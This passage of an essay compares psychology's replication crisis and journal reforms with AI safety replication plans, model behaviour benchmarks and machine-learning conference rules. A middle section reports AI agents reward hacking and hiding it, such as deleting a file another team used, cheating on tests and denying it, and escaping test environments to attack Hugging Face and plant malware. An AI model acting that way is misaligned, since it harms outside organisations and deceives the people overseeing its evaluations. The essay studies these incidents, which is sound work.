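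The original effects would have shrunk somewhat in any case, because the teams replicated only positive results, and a study is more likely to be positive when chance has inflated its effect. The teams also started from a random sample of papers but replicated only those for which they could find willing and suitably equipped researchers, which may have made the final set unrepresentative. The success rate also depends on the definition of success. SCORE applied thirteen criteria, and the rates ranged from 29% to 75%. The highest rate came from pooling the original data with the new data, which counts the original result as evidence in its own favour.

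Yet when analysts judged for themselves whether a replication had succeeded, they almost always went by statistical significance. This helps to explain why the 2015 figures had such force. Psychologists had long treated p < .05 as the standard for a finding, and the replicators applied the same test. The replicators were also psychologists, so critics could not easily dismiss them as outsiders who did not understand experiments. Because they followed one procedure for 100 studies, critics could not blame the total on one laboratory's mistakes.

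Cohen was also an insider who judged the discipline by its own standards. But he had calculated a risk, and his readers' own studies seemed to show that they had escaped it. The simulation explained why those studies had appeared to work, and the replications showed that many of them had not. A psychologist who had added ten participants to rescue an experiment could now see that the methodologists' criticism applied to them.

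Public failure seems to have sped up a change in psychology for which reformers already had remedies. The evidence is mostly timing, though, and cheap online tools, which were spreading in the same years, may also have contributed. The history doesn't show that a low enough replication rate produces reform by itself. Psychology, business and economics all had success rates between 42.5% and 49% in SCORE, but only psychology had the public crisis. Economists and political scientists had also taken up open practices earlier than psychologists, so a discipline can change without a scandal of this kind.

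### A team to replicate AI safety papers

The closest counterpart to these projects in machine learning is a 2026 plan for a team that would replicate AI safety research. Its author wrote *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* after more than 50 hours of conversations, on the day of applying for funding. The author complained that nobody had systematically checked the field's empirical papers. Individual researchers do repeat new safety results, sometimes within hours of publication, but they may report the outcome only on social media, which leaves no overall count of how many results replicate.

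The team would rerun a paper's published code, which should usually give the same numbers, and also write the program afresh from the paper's description to see whether the result returned. It would then check whether the claim survives a statistical test and holds for more than one family of models, and whether the authors compared their method with a properly built alternative. If the team and the original authors could not agree, the team would publish the authors' comment with its own report. The plan was to begin with a summer pilot and to hire people in person rather than offer bounties, because the computing for even a small replication can cost thousands of dollars.

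The author proposes five criteria for choosing papers:

- how much the paper shapes public discussion, policy or the practice of AI companies
- how much other important research depends on it
- how unlikely it seems to replicate or to apply more generally
- how much time and money the replication would take
- how recent it is, since a check within weeks can still influence follow-up work

These criteria are sensible for finding errors that matter, but poor for measuring a field. If a team picks doubtful papers, its failure rate will be a poor estimate of the rate across safety research. The 2015 project's results could be used to assess psychology more broadly because the project defined its pool of studies in advance. The plan's author does not seem to want such a figure. The author compares hunting for "bad" papers to hunting for haunted houses, because people with a mandate to find them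 will find them, and expects most replications to turn up no more than two very minor problems. That attitude may keep relations with authors friendly, but it may also mean giving up the kind of embarrassing total that got psychologists' attention.

One commenter objected, asking for a safety paper from the previous five years that had gone unquestioned for so long that an early replication would have saved other researchers effort. The author offered a paper by the research group Redwood Research on training a model against adversarial examples. The researchers later conceded that parts of their write-up had been misleading. This example shows that a prominent safety claim can mislead, but it only partly supports the case for an outside team, because the researchers corrected themselves.

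Another commenter thought that AI companies must already replicate useful techniques when they adopt them. The author doubted this and replied that even if they did, outsiders would never see the results. The reply seems right for safety claims, which policymakers and the public also have to judge. Another objection was that any finding draws scrutiny once enough people rely on it, as happened to a much-cited graph by the evaluation group METR. The author would rather find faults before others build on the work.

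All of this concerns standards of evidence inside safety research. It leaves open whether other researchers test their models for misuse at all.

### Public scores for models

Measures of how models behave address that question more directly. On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) gets credit for a task by cheating. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

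The tests ran each model through 25 scenarios multiple times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, while xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. This large uncertainty matters when ranking the leading models but hardly affects the gap between the top and bottom.

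The tracker, which comes from machine-learning researchers, gives developers the kind of shared measure that psychologists got in 2015, but it is harder to check. Gray Swan has a good reason to keep the test items private, since developers could otherwise train on them, but this prevents other teams from repeating the test exactly. The company pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. One of its founders, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. None of this makes the scores wrong, but readers have to take more on trust than readers of the psychology replications did.

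In July, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked. But there is not yet a single measure of good behaviour, so a developer with a bad result can point to a different test. Google's newest models, for example, did poorly on cheating compared with OpenAI's, but were among the best at resisting hostile instructions hidden in the material an agent reads.

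Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of agents misbehaving that users posted publicly, sorted into categories by a language model. It rates 3.4% of them as severe. The reports are unverified, and nobody knows how many sessions passed without trouble, so the collection can show what kinds of things go wrong but not how often. Developers also publish measures. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes the company's own tests and monitoring and where each falls short, including the problem that a model may recognise a test.

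### Agents that left their tests

In 2026, AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked other organisations during safety-related testing. In July, OpenAI's agents were working on a cybersecurity benchmark in an environment that was supposed to be offline. They got out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share models. According to Faisal, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its part five days later. Anthropic disclosed that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

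*More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reported further cases, all disclosed on a single day in August. In a test by the UK institute, an agent had faked identities to plant malware. OpenAI disclosed two more escapes, and one of the agents in that day's disclosures had broken into a real website.

Regulators reacted within months. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the European Commission's AI Office sent both companies requests for information after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that by December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. Officially, the Commission had sent only the requests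 and was still assessing the replies. Lawyers dispute whether the EU's AI Act, which exempts research, covers accidents during internal tests.

Psychologists never faced a response of this kind, since no regulator fines a researcher for a finding that does not replicate. This pressure is stronger, but it may discourage companies from reporting failures, which is one of the four safety practices discussed here. A company that describes an escape in detail gives investigators evidence. In the adoption condition, this adds to c, the cost of the practice, unless hiding an incident carries a larger penalty. OpenAI had little to gain from staying silent about the Hugging Face incident, because Hugging Face had already spoken about it. A company is more tempted to stay silent when an agent leaves its test and no outsider notices.

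### Whose reputation suffers

A failed replication casts doubt on a particular psychologist's finding and on methods that most of their colleagues share. An escaped agent embarrasses OpenAI or Anthropic, but a doctoral student who trains small models at a university can read about the Hugging Face attack, disapprove, and see no connection with the model she plans to release next week. Like the Stapel case, the incident puts little pressure on everyone else to change, because they can condemn it and continue as before.

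The comparison with Stapel is not quite fair to the people who run such tests, because OpenAI, Anthropic and a government institute all had agents act outside the limits of a test within a few months. That pattern suggests a problem with ordinary practice in testing agents, much as Bem's article did for experiments. Evaluators have the same reason to re-examine their methods that social psychologists had in 2011, and they are a small enough group to know one another's work. Researchers who publish safety claims have that reason too, because a replication team would be checking their findings. For everybody else in machine learning, a public failure has no such connection to their own conduct.

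Machine-learning researchers could draw a random sample of the models released with papers at a major conference, test them for misuse, and publish the share that failed. They would be wise not to name the models, because a list of failures would also help people find models to misuse. The result could still create pressure to change. The false-positive simulation named no offenders, but psychologists recognised their own practices in it.

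Psychologists already agreed that a finding should replicate, so a low replication rate meant they had failed by their own standard. The harder problem is that machine-learning researchers have no comparable agreement that a released model should pass a misuse test. An author whose model failed one could reply that nobody had ever asked for the test.

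## Journal rules in psychology: badges, requirements and checks

Nobody asked psychologists to share their data until 2014, when some of their journals began to. A journal can reward a practice, require it, or check that authors have carried it out. *Psychological Science*, the flagship journal of the Association for Psychological Science (APS), has tried all three in turn.

There is little direct evidence on whether such measures work. Dudda, Kormann and colleagues (2025), in *Open science interventions to improve reproducibility and replicability of research*, found 105 studies, from all disciplines, of attempts to make research more reproducible or replicable. In 63 of them, a journal or publisher had introduced the measure. Only 15 studies tested directly whether results could be reproduced or replicated. The rest measured something that might help, such as data sharing. Five of the 105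 studies were randomised experiments.

### Badges

In January 2014 *Psychological Science* began to offer authors badges for open data, open materials and preregistration, with no penalty for those who declined. After the journal accepted an article, its author could apply by showing the editors that, for instance, the data were in a public repository. The journal then printed a small symbol at the top of the article.

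In *Badges to Acknowledge Open Practices*, Kidwell, Lazarević and colleagues (2016) compared *Psychological Science* with four other psychology journals that had no badges. They read all 2,478 empirical articles the five journals published between 2012 and May 2015. At *Psychological Science*, the share of articles reporting open data rose from 2.5% before the badges to 22.8% after them, and reached 39.4% in the first half of 2015. At the other journals, the share stayed at about 2–3%.

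The coders also opened the files and found that all 46 articles with a data badge had the data where they were supposed to be, and in 38 cases the data looked complete. Of the 18 articles in the journal that said their data were online but had no badge, only seven had complete data. Badges had written criteria and an editor briefly checked for them, which probably explains much of the difference, though careful authors may also have been more likely to apply.

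In the adoption condition, a badge is a small reward subtracted from c, the cost of the practice. It may also raise x, the share of peers a researcher believes are sharing. The Center for Open Science's *Open Science Badges enhance openness, a core value of scientific practice* relies on this second effect, arguing that researchers who see colleagues share will conclude that the norms have changed. It reports that more than 100 journals offer badges.

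Nobody assigned the badges at random, and Nosek, whose Center promotes them, co-wrote the study. Kidwell and colleagues thought it implausible that the badges had simply attracted authors who already shared their data, because such authors were very rare and the journal rejected about 93% of submissions. The critic Hilda Bastian made the better objection that the journal introduced four other changes in 2014, so nobody can say how much of the rise the badges caused. Rowhani-Farid and Barnett (2018), in *Badges for sharing data and code at Biostatistics*, found this objection reasonable. In PLOS Blogs' *The Metascience Movement Needs to be More Self-Critical*, Bastian later treated the enthusiasm for badges as a near-textbook case of reformers believing what they wanted to believe.

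I.e. something at *Psychological Science* clearly worked, but it may have been the whole package.

*Did awarding badges increase data sharing in BMJ Open?* (Rowhani-Farid, Aldcroft and Barnett, 2020) reports a randomised trial at the medical journal that found no effect. The researchers emailed participating authors about data sharing and offered half of them a badge. After exclusions, two of the 57 articles in the badge group had open data, as did two of the 54 in the other group. The researchers had wanted 171 articles per group but got 80 before exclusions, so they could easily have missed a modest effect. They would almost certainly have detected a rise to 39%, which would have meant about 22 articles with open data in the badge group.

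The two studies disagree, but they could both be right because they measured different things. The before-and-after comparison captured everything that changed at one journal. The trial isolated the offer of a badge, but it also removed one of the ways badges are supposed to work. Authors in both groups submitted to the same journal and read the same articles, so x was the same for both. Only the private value of the badge differed, and it seems to have been close to zero. Nosek made a related point to the trial's authors, noting that *Psychological Science* had publicised its badges on articles, on its website and in weekly emails.

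The trial also studied medical researchers, who have to protect patients, rather than psychologists. In each group, 56% offered their data only on request. If they have such strong reasons not to share openly, a small reward will not persuade them. The trial is therefore good evidence that an emailed offer does little to change what medical researchers do, but weak evidence about a journal-wide scheme for psychologists. Randomising journals would be a better test, but far more expensive.

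*The Evolution of Data Sharing Practices in the Psychological Literature* (Neve and Rousselet, 2025) tracks the same journals to the end of 2019. By mid-2018, nearly every sampled article in *Psychological Science* had a statement about its data. The badges may not fully explain this either. Rowhani-Farid and colleagues cite an analysis in which the early rise stopped in 2016, and in 2017 the journal's editor announced that authors must share their data with reviewers. *Clinical Psychological Science* introduced badges in 2016, but little changed there for about two years.

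In three journals without any policy, sharing stayed close to zero for six years, even as badges multiplied in one of psychology's best-known journals. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a practice will spread by example. A machine-learning conference that rewarded misuse testing might likewise change only the papers submitted to it.

### What the badged data were worth

An open-data badge suggests that a reader could check the results. *Incentivising research data sharing* describes an attempt to check 25 articles that had earned the badge in 2014–15. The checkers could reproduce the relevant numbers in nine articles on their own and in six more with the authors' help. In the other ten, at least some of the numbers could not be reproduced. The main obstacle was unclear descriptions of the analyses.

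Later articles did no better. In April 2019 *Psychological Science* published its first issue in which every research article had the data badge. For *What's in a Badge?*, Crüwell and colleagues had at least three people try to reproduce the results of each of the 14 articles. The journal meant the badge to cover both data and analysis code. All 14 articles provided some data, but only six provided code. The team rated one article as exactly reproducible.

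Replication Index's *Is Open Science More than a Brand?* (2025) criticizes the journal for using badges to brand itself as a leader in open science, and questions whether the research it publishes is any better. The badge certified only that files existed, so readers who took it as a mark of sound research were reading too much into it. Readers could make the same mistake with a badge for misuse testing on machine-learning papers if nobody examined the tests.

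### Mandatory data sharing

The journal *Cognition* made data sharing a condition of publication in 2015. This raises the penalty for not complying, r in the adoption condition, because the journal can reject an article if its author refuses to share the data.

*Data availability, reusability, and analytic reproducibility* (Hardwicke, Mathur and colleagues, 2018) compared articles published in *Cognition* before and after its data-sharing rule. The share stating that data were available rose from 25% to 78%. Sharing had already been increasing, so the team modelled the earlier trend and found that the rise after the rule was steeper. They had no comparison journal, so they could not rule out the effect of some other change at *Cognition* in the same period.

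They then judged whether the data were reusable, meaning that a reader could open them, that nothing necessary was missing, and that the labels made sense. Among articles that said their data were available, the reusable share rose from 22% to 62%. As a share of all articles, reusable data therefore went from

0.25 × 0.22 ≈ 6% to 0.78 × 0.62 ≈ 48%.

That is a large improvement, and also a rule that about half of authors did not satisfy in substance.

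The team tried to reproduce the main results of 35 articles with reusable data. They succeeded unaided with 11 and with the authors' help for another 11. In each of the remaining 13, they could not reproduce at least one number to within 10% of the published value. Across all 35 articles, about 95% of the numbers were within that margin, and the team saw no clear sign that the errors had seriously affected any article's conclusions. Each article took 2 to 25 hours.

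*Cognition* required authors to share their data, whereas the 25 badged articles came from researchers who had volunteered. The checkers eventually reproduced 63% of the *Cognition* articles in full and 60% of the badged ones. The requirement got many more people to post their data, and their data were not obviously worse than the volunteers'. Most psychologists had never learned to prepare an analysis so that a stranger could reproduce it, and they did not learn it from either a badge or a rule.

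Data became little more reusable as authors gained experience with the policies. Neve and Rousselet found that the share of papers with data availability statements at *Cognition* kept rising towards 100%, while the share with reusable data at both journals stayed near 50% for years after the policies began. Authors had learned to include the statement, the part of the rule that an editor could check at a glance.

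*Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across the social sciences. The team looked for the data behind 600 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 62 journals. Authors supplied data for only 24% of the papers. The team then reran the analyses it could and grouped the results by what each journal required.

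| Journal's requirement | Papers with data available | Tested papers that reproduced precisely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 40.3% |
| Data | 87.5% | 70.5% |
| Data and code | 66.2% | 71.9% |
| Data, code and a check by the journal | 100.0% | 65.0% |

Requirements look better in the table, but the table partly compares disciplines. In 2018, 78% of the economics and political science journals had at least one of these rules, compared with 7% of the others. Economists and political scientists may have had better habits anyway. Only two of the 62 journals ran checks that year, so the bottom row is very weak evidence. Miske and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

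Having the code made a clearer difference. The analysts precisely reproduced 75% of papers when they had both the data and the code, compared with 43% when they had only the data and had to write the code from the paper's description.

### The TOP Guidelines

Journals can take such rules from the Transparency and Openness Promotion (TOP) Guidelines, which Nosek and others published in 2015. The guidelines covered eight areas, including data, code, materials, preregistration and replication. The rules have three levels of strictness. Level 1 requires disclosure, Level 2 requires sharing, and Level 3 requires verification, which for data means that somebody reruns the analysis before publication.

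The 2025 revision separates what authors do from what others verify. It lists seven research practices, which authors can disclose, share, or have an independent party certify. It adds two kinds of verification, one for reproducibility and one for whether authors reported all the results they had planned to. It also describes four types of study that test a claim further, including replications and registered reports. The change makes sense given that *Cognition*'s sharing rule, which lacked verification, had produced many unusable files.

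More than 5,000 journals had signed the original guidelines by 2019, according to Rowhani-Farid and colleagues. Signing committed a journal to consider the standards, without having to adopt any particular level. Journals have been much slower to adopt strict rules. Of the 62 journals that Miske and colleagues followed, 17 required data sharing in 2018 and 32 did by mid-2025. The number that checked reproducibility before publication rose from two to 12. The 62 include many of the best-known journals in their fields, so the average journal may well be further behind.

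Even *Psychological Science* took ten years to move from badges to a requirement. An APS committee recommended Level 2 for the association's empirical journals in 2021. For 2022, the journal planned to adopt it in five of the eight areas but keep the sharing of data, code and materials voluntary while the editors collected authors' reasons for not sharing. The editors wanted a good list of valid exemptions before they made sharing compulsory.

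### Whether incentives favour those who opt out

Simine Vazire, a psychologist at the University of Melbourne, became editor-in-chief in January 2024 and ended the badges. Vazire's talk slides in *Lessons from Psychology's Replication Crisis* give the reason: "If transparency is optional, incentives will always favor those who opt out."

The argument isn't in the slides, but it is easy to supply. Sharing data takes time and exposes mistakes. An author who keeps the data private avoids both and can tell a tidier story, which editors have tended to prefer. In the adoption condition, r = 0 for an optional practice, so opting out is better for the author whenever s·x is less than c. The claim that opting out is *always* better implies that peer approval can never outweigh the drawbacks of sharing.

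That claim is too strong. In April 2019, every research article in an issue of Vazire's own journal had an open-data badge, almost five years before the journal required authors to make their data public. Badges were optional, though authors already had to share data with reviewers, and some may have suspected that editors liked badges.

A narrower version of the claim is well supported. Voluntary measures can establish an easy, visible practice at a journal whose editors push hard for it, but they are a poor way to get laborious, invisible work done. In that same issue, eight of the 14 articles came without code. Authors supplied the part readers would notice and often left out the part that would have taken more work and exposed more errors. Where few colleagues shared, as at *BMJ Open* and the psychology journals without policies, opting out remained normal.

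Vazire's claim probably fits misuse testing better than it fits data sharing, because a group that skips the test saves money and releases its model sooner.

### Checks before acceptance

The submission guidelines of Psychological Science (2026) now require authors to post their data, materials and analysis scripts when they submit an article. Editors can grant exemptions, and they view requests to protect participants more favorably than requests based on the author's own interests. Each article must also include a transparency statement between the introduction and the methods. The statement covers whether the authors preregistered each study, where to find its data, materials and scripts, and any funding, conflicts of interest and use of AI.

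When the reviewers are satisfied, the journal accepts the article conditionally and sends it to a team of Statistics, Transparency and Rigor (STAR) editors. APS's *Vazire Outlines Goals for Transparency, Diversity in Psychological Science* announced their appointment in 2024. Someone runs the authors' scripts on their data and compares the output with every number in the article. If any numbers differ, the authors have to resolve the discrepancies before the journal will publish the article.

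This raises r, as a mandate does, but the penalty depends on whether the file works. That makes it much harder to comply in form only than at *Cognition*, where an author could satisfy an editor with a link to a badly labelled file. The rule also raises c, because authors must write instructions that a stranger can follow. Psychological Science's *Research Transparency Statement tools* reduce that work a little by composing the statement from an author's answers to a series of questions.

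Most of the new work falls on the journal. Psychological Science's *Call for Volunteers* asks for people, including graduate students, to join REPEAT, a network of checkers. It estimates 1 to 10 hours per manuscript, often over several rounds with the authors, and expects at least four checks a year from each volunteer. A journal that accepted 100 articles a year would need 25 volunteers doing the minimum, and between 100 and 1,000 hours of skilled and apparently unpaid work. To limit the burden, the call lets volunteers report that a result fails to reproduce without finding out why, and leave the authors to fix it.

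AI agents might take over some of this work. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Computational Reproducibility Checks* (2026) reports a test on 16 articles from 2025 that had passed the journal's own check. Given the authors' scripts, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reproduced 73% of the target results and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced 70%. Without the scripts, both reproduced about 40%. A typical Claude run with scripts took seven minutes and cost about two dollars.

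People had already reproduced these articles, so the failures were the agents' own. The scores also depend on how rounding is treated, and under a stricter rule GPT-5.5's score fell to 57%. Both companies have since released stronger models, which would probably do better. For now, an editor could not take an agent's failure as a sign that an article was wrong. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) found no advantage from AI help when teams of researchers assessed reproducibility, though again with older models.

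It will be hard to tell from the published articles how much the checks achieve, because if the journal does its job, nearly all the articles will reproduce, including those that would have reproduced without a check. The share of conditionally accepted manuscripts that fail their first check would be a more useful measure.

A study can pass a check and still be weak, and Vazire concedes in her slides that transparency does not guarantee credibility. Rerunning the evaluation code behind a safety claim would catch a wrong score but not a badly chosen test.

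### Whether authors follow their preregistrations

*Psychological Science* does not require preregistration, although editors consider it. In medicine, many jurisdictions legally require researchers to register clinical trials, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

A preregistered plan protects readers only if somebody compares it with the published article. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Dream to Reality*, made that comparison for the articles that *Psychological Science* published with a preregistration badge between February 2015 and November 2017. Of the 27 studies, 25 departed from their plans, and only one of those 25 was published with every departure disclosed.

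Departing from a preregistered plan is not misconduct, since equipment breaks and a planned analysis can turn out to be unsuitable. In its guidelines, the journal calls a preregistration "a plan, not a prison" and accepts that authors almost always deviate. It now tells authors to state whether they deviated and recommends a standard table for the details. This is sensible, because the problem with the earlier articles was that readers did not know what had changed.

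Preregistration may also do less than its advocates hoped. *Preregistration in Practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2024) compared 193 preregistered studies with 193 related studies that weren't preregistered. The preregistered studies had larger samples and more often used a calculation to justify their sample size. But they reported positive results about as often, and their effects were no smaller. If preregistration had stopped researchers from searching for significant results, one would expect fewer positive findings. Researchers who preregistered still had to get their studies published, and positive results still helped with that.

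### Registered reports

Registered reports remove that pressure because the journal decides whether to accept a paper before the results exist. At *Psychological Science*, the process works as follows.

1. The authors submit the introduction, hypotheses, procedure and planned analysis, with a calculation of the sample size they need.
2. Reviewers judge whether the question matters and whether the method can answer it. They also look for quality checks that would reveal a failed experiment whatever the result.
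3. The journal rejects the plan or accepts the article in principle, and then registers the approved plan on the Open Science Framework.
4. The authors run the study. If something forces a change, they must consult the editor before they finish collecting data. A substantial change means withdrawing the article and starting again.
5. The authors submit the full article. They report every registered analysis, and put any others in a separate section marked as exploratory.
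6. Reviewers check that the authors kept to the plan and that the conclusions follow from the data. They may not object that the result is dull or inconclusive.

Unlike an ordinary preregistration, this plan has readers who must compare it with the article. When independent teams want to repeat a study that the journal published earlier, the journal judges their plans on rigour alone and assumes the question is important.

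*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary articles. Authors reported support for their first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the registered reports.

Some of this gap must come from the choice of studies. Authors may save the format for hypotheses they doubt, since they lose nothing if the result is negative. More than half of the registered reports were replications, and people often replicate findings they suspect are wrong. But even among the 30 that tested something new, only 50% of the results were positive.

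Selection of this kind also cannot make the 96% believable. Suppose that a share t of the hypotheses psychologists test are true, that a study detects a true effect with probability w, and that 5% of the false hypotheses look true by chance. The share of positive results is then

t·w + 0.05·(1 − t).

With statistical power of w = 0.8, a common target when researchers plan their samples, the share of positive results cannot exceed 80% even if every hypothesis is true. To reach 96% without selective reporting, psychologists would need studies that never miss an effect and hypotheses that are right about 96% of the time. Cohen's work on sample sizes suggests that this is unlikely. The ordinary literature therefore leaves out or reworks a great many negative results. Registered reports seem to recover at least some of them, but how many is uncertain because authors were not randomly assigned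 to the format.

Uptake of registered reports has been modest. The 71 articles were all that the team could find in psychology by late 2018, five years after *Cortex* announced the format. Hundreds of journals have offered it since, but offering it takes a journal little effort if few authors use it. Editors have also been slow to invite replications of any kind. Vazire and Nosek (2023), in *Introduction to Special Topic "Is Psychology Self-Correcting?"*, cite a count in which the share of social psychology journals whose websites explicitly welcome replications rose from 12% in 2015 to 25% in 2022.

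Registered reports lower the burden on the researcher, c, by promising publication, which is worth a great deal to someone who needs articles. They also raise it, because the author has to wait for reviewers before collecting any data, and a doctoral student with three years of funding may not have time to wait.

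## Conference rules in machine learning: impact statements, checklists and ethics review

Machine-learning researchers publish most of their leading work at annual conferences, so conference organizers can set the kind of rules that journal editors set in psychology. The best-known conferences are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Authors submit complete papers, other researchers review them, and the conference publishes the ones it accepts. In 2019 NeurIPS accepted about a fifth of its 6,743 submissions. Conferences help decide which research gets attention and legitimacy, and *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) argues that they therefore share responsibility for what they accept.

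A journal editor can send a manuscript back several times, but a conference has to decide on thousands of papers by a fixed date and recruits many of its reviewers from among the authors. A conference also can't keep a paper from the public. NeurIPS (2026) lets authors post papers online before review, so people may already be using a model when a reviewer first reads about it. Rejecting the paper then denies the authors some prestige but doesn't stop people from using the model.

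### The reproducibility programme of 2019

NeurIPS's first rules of this kind concerned standards of evidence. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes the conference's programme, which included a code-sharing policy, a public challenge to reproduce papers, and a checklist.

Under its code policy, NeurIPS expected accepted papers to come with code for experiments with new algorithms, but did not require it. Some researchers objected that their data were confidential, that their software was proprietary, or that few outsiders could afford to rerun the largest experiments. Still, the share of accepted papers with code rose from under 50% in 2018 to about 75% in 2019, and many company authors who had submitted papers without code supplied it after acceptance. ICML, which had a different policy of telling authors that it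 would consider available code in its decisions, reached 67% in 2019. Sharing was probably rising across the field, so the NeurIPS policy may explain only part of the increase.

Badges at *Psychological Science* raised the share of articles with open data from almost nothing to about 39% in a year and a half. Machine-learning researchers started from a much higher level of sharing, and sharing code took them less extra work because they had to write it anyway.

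Reviewers often did not look at a paper's code. In the survey after the 2019 review, 5,298 responses indicated that a paper came with code, 2,255 that the reviewer had looked at it, and 1,315 that it had been useful.

Authors had to complete the checklist, but nobody systematically verified their answers, and some look odd. For 89% of submissions, authors said they had described how they ran their experiments, yet for 36% they marked error bars, which show the uncertainty in a result, as not applicable. So for at least 25% of submissions (89 + 36 − 100), authors reported experiments but said error bars did not apply. The checklist resembled the data statements in psychology journals, which authors learned to supply without making their data any more usable.

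Volunteers for the challenge, many of them students on university courses, signed up to reproduce 173 papers, about 12% of those accepted. The organisers published the reports but no overall success rate, because they thought most of the findings were too detailed for a single score. That was fair to the individual papers, but it left the field without an equivalent of psychology's 2015 count of failed replications.

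Pineau and colleagues showed that people shared more code and that a third of reviewers found the checklist useful, but they had no conclusive evidence that the research was better.

### The impact statements of 2020

In 2020 NeurIPS began requiring every paper to include an impact statement describing the work's possible good and bad effects on society. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers.

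The average statement had 169 words, or about seven sentences. The shortest was "Not applicable", and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3, had 4,337 words. About 10% of papers effectively opted out. The researchers counted these by treating any statement of more than 60 words as a genuine attempt and reading the 361 shorter ones, of which 74 were ambiguous. The opt-out rate was 25% for theory papers and 2% for papers on applications. NeurIPS had said that very theoretical papers could opt out, so it is perhaps more surprising that three quarters of theory papers did not.

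Authors wrote more about benefits than harms. The average statement contained 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 synonyms of "negative". Synonyms of "strength" were about twice as common as synonyms of "limitation". This is a crude measure, since an author who mentions a use in medicine implies a benefit without using any counted words. But another team that read 300 of the statements found that some authors left out harms or denied there were any.

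In a survey that Ashurst and colleagues cite, most authors had spent less than two hours on the statement, and almost half had spent less than one. They had little reason to spend longer, because NeurIPS set no standard of quality and, according to *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022), could not reject a paper on ethical grounds alone that year. In the adoption condition, the penalty r applied to leaving out the statement but not to writing a poor one. Psychologists similarly satisfy a journal's rule by offering their data "upon request".

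Some authors did take the task seriously. Several of GPT-3's authors had worked mainly on misuse, fairness and other social effects, which the paper discussed at length. This is weak evidence for the requirement because OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages the year before and might well have done the analysis anyway. Ashurst and colleagues also caution against judging the idea by a single year in which authors had few examples and little guidance.

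An impact statement is also not a safety practice in itself, because an author can write thoughtfully about how criminals might use a model without testing whether the model would help them.

### From statement to checklist

The requirement lasted one year. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, who chaired the 2021 conference, read the responses to an author survey and consulted researchers inside and outside the field. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (2021), they concluded that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom over where to discuss it.

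The chairs therefore merged the reproducibility checklist and the impact statement into one list of questions and put it in the paper template, hoping that authors would think about the questions while writing. The list asked specifically about negative effects, which corrected one weakness of the 2020 rule. Authors could answer "no" to a question without facing rejection for it, and the chairs asked reviewers to reward candour. This corresponded to the weakest level of psychology's Transparency and Openness Promotion Guidelines, which only requires authors to disclose what they did.

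The new arrangement had drawbacks. The 2020 statement had not counted towards the page limit, but in 2021 any discussion of harms did. The chairs added a ninth page and encouraged authors to use it for that discussion, but authors could fill it with another experiment. Without a separate section in each paper, it would also be much harder for researchers to repeat the 2020 count and for readers to notice whether their colleagues discussed harms at all.

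Ethics review also became somewhat stronger in 2021. Reviewers could already flag a paper to send it to ethics experts for comment, and from that year NeurIPS could also reject a paper on ethical grounds alone, although Liu and colleagues quote its chairs as calling the process "educational, not prohibitive". Bengio, Raji and colleagues had set out to expand the review after a pilot in 2020, as they describe in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (2021). According to Nishi and colleagues, the 2021 review led to several conditional acceptances and one rejection. Reviewers flagged 4.37% of papers in 2022 and 3.77% in 2023 (NeurIPS, 2023).

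Other conferences borrowed from the NeurIPS checklist, much as psychology journals chose their rules from a shared set of options. NAACL, a conference on language processing, based its own largely on that checklist and other existing ones, according to its *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research*.

### The rules in 2026

The three conferences now ask for different things. In the table, area chairs are researchers who each supervise a group of reviewers, and program chairs run the whole review process.

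| | NeurIPS | ICML | ICLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required of authors | A checklist on reproducibility, ethics and social impact | An impact statement, which can be a stock sentence | Acknowledgement of the code of ethics |
| Encouraged | Code and data | Code, which counts in the decision | Ethics and reproducibility statements |
| Who checks for ethical problems | Reviewers and area chairs, who can call in ethics reviewers | Reviewers and area chairs, who can call in ethics reviewers | Reviewers, who can flag possible breaches of the code |
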